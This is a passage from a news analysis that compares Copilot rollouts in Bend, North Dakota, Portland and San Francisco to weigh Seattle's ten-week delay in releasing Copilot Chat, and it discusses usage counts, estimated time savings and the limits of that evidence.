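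Bend, a city in central Oregon, also chose a single chatbot, restricting employees to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its information security manager, Adam Young, told The Source, a local newspaper, in December 2025 that the city began work on AI rules when it realised that employees were already using ChatGPT. Young called Copilot a "real productivity boost" for many of them but gave no figures. By his account, Bend, like Everett, saw Copilot mainly as a way to control existing chatbot use.

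### North Dakota's usage figures

North Dakota has published a count of Copilot users after a wide release, which Seattle has not done. Nearly 3,000 state employees were using Copilot each month as of June 2026, according to NDIT, the state's information technology agency. Microsoft told the state that, for its size, it had the highest rate of active Copilot use of any state government. Microsoft has the data to make that comparison, but it also sells the product and benefits from the publicity.

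Every state employee with a Microsoft 365 licence can use Copilot Chat, and agencies then decide whether anyone needs the paid product. This order is sensible because agencies can see who uses the free tool heavily before they buy licences. The 3,000 users therefore probably have very different products. The corrections department, for example, connected Copilot to its internal document library and reported that long manual searches now take seconds, but a Seattle employee with only Copilot Chat should not expect the same result.

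NDIT put the average gain at five to six hours a month, with some advanced users gaining up to 20. That average is 1.2 to 1.4 hours a week, about half of what Seattle's survey respondents reported, possibly because North Dakota's figure covers a wider group than the most enthusiastic testers in a trial. But the agency did not explain how it calculated the hours, and if they come from a survey, they have the same weaknesses as Seattle's. Monthly users may also include people who opened the chatbot only once.

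North Dakota's rules resemble Seattle's. Employees must keep sensitive information out of unapproved tools, and a person must review AI-assisted work before the public sees it. The state already used Copilot heavily but was also evaluating ChatGPT and Claude for use alongside it, evidently because it thought they might do some jobs better. This is relevant to Seattle, which blocks tools it has not approved.

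### What this means for Seattle's ten weeks

Seattle's delay does not seem unusually long compared with those of other governments. San Francisco took almost as long to go from trial to release. Portland's proposed freeze would last about 13 months, more than five times as long as Wilson's pause. If Seattle had kept to Harrell's late-February date, it would have been only a month or two ahead of Portland.

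North Dakota's figures give a second estimate of the time Seattle's employees lost. At 1.2 to 1.4 hours a week, a regular user would have saved about 11 to 13 hours between late February and 4 May, compared with about 24 hours based on Seattle's survey. The lower figure seems more realistic for an average user across a whole government, though it leaves out the time a new user needs to learn the tool.

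Portland's draft is most useful as an example of how to pause, because it sets an expiry date and lists what the city must do before the freeze can end early. Wilson published neither for Copilot Chat, so employees could not tell how long they would wait, and outsiders could not check whether the city had used the time well. The risk of written conditions is that useful tools could sit unused until the end of 2027 only because Portland struggles to hire someone to run its privacy office.

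Differences between the governments limit any comparison of their results. San Francisco runs a public hospital, and its agreement with Microsoft includes terms for protected health information. One employee the city quoted praising AI is a clinical pharmacist who writes patient education materials. Many of Seattle's police and utility employees spend little of the day writing. Washington's records laws do not apply in California, Oregon or North Dakota, so a release that was simple there might have needed more preparation in Seattle. The software also differed, since San Francisco started with GPT-4o in July 2025 and North Dakota's numbers come from a year later.

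These examples may also favour successes, since governments have more reason to announce how many hours a chatbot saves when they are pleased with it. San Francisco's and North Dakota's figures come from announcements promoting their programmes. The figures are decent evidence that a large government can give its staff Copilot Chat and that many of them will use it. They can't show that Seattle would have served its residents better by doing so in February, because neither government published waiting times, error rates or complaints from before and after its release.
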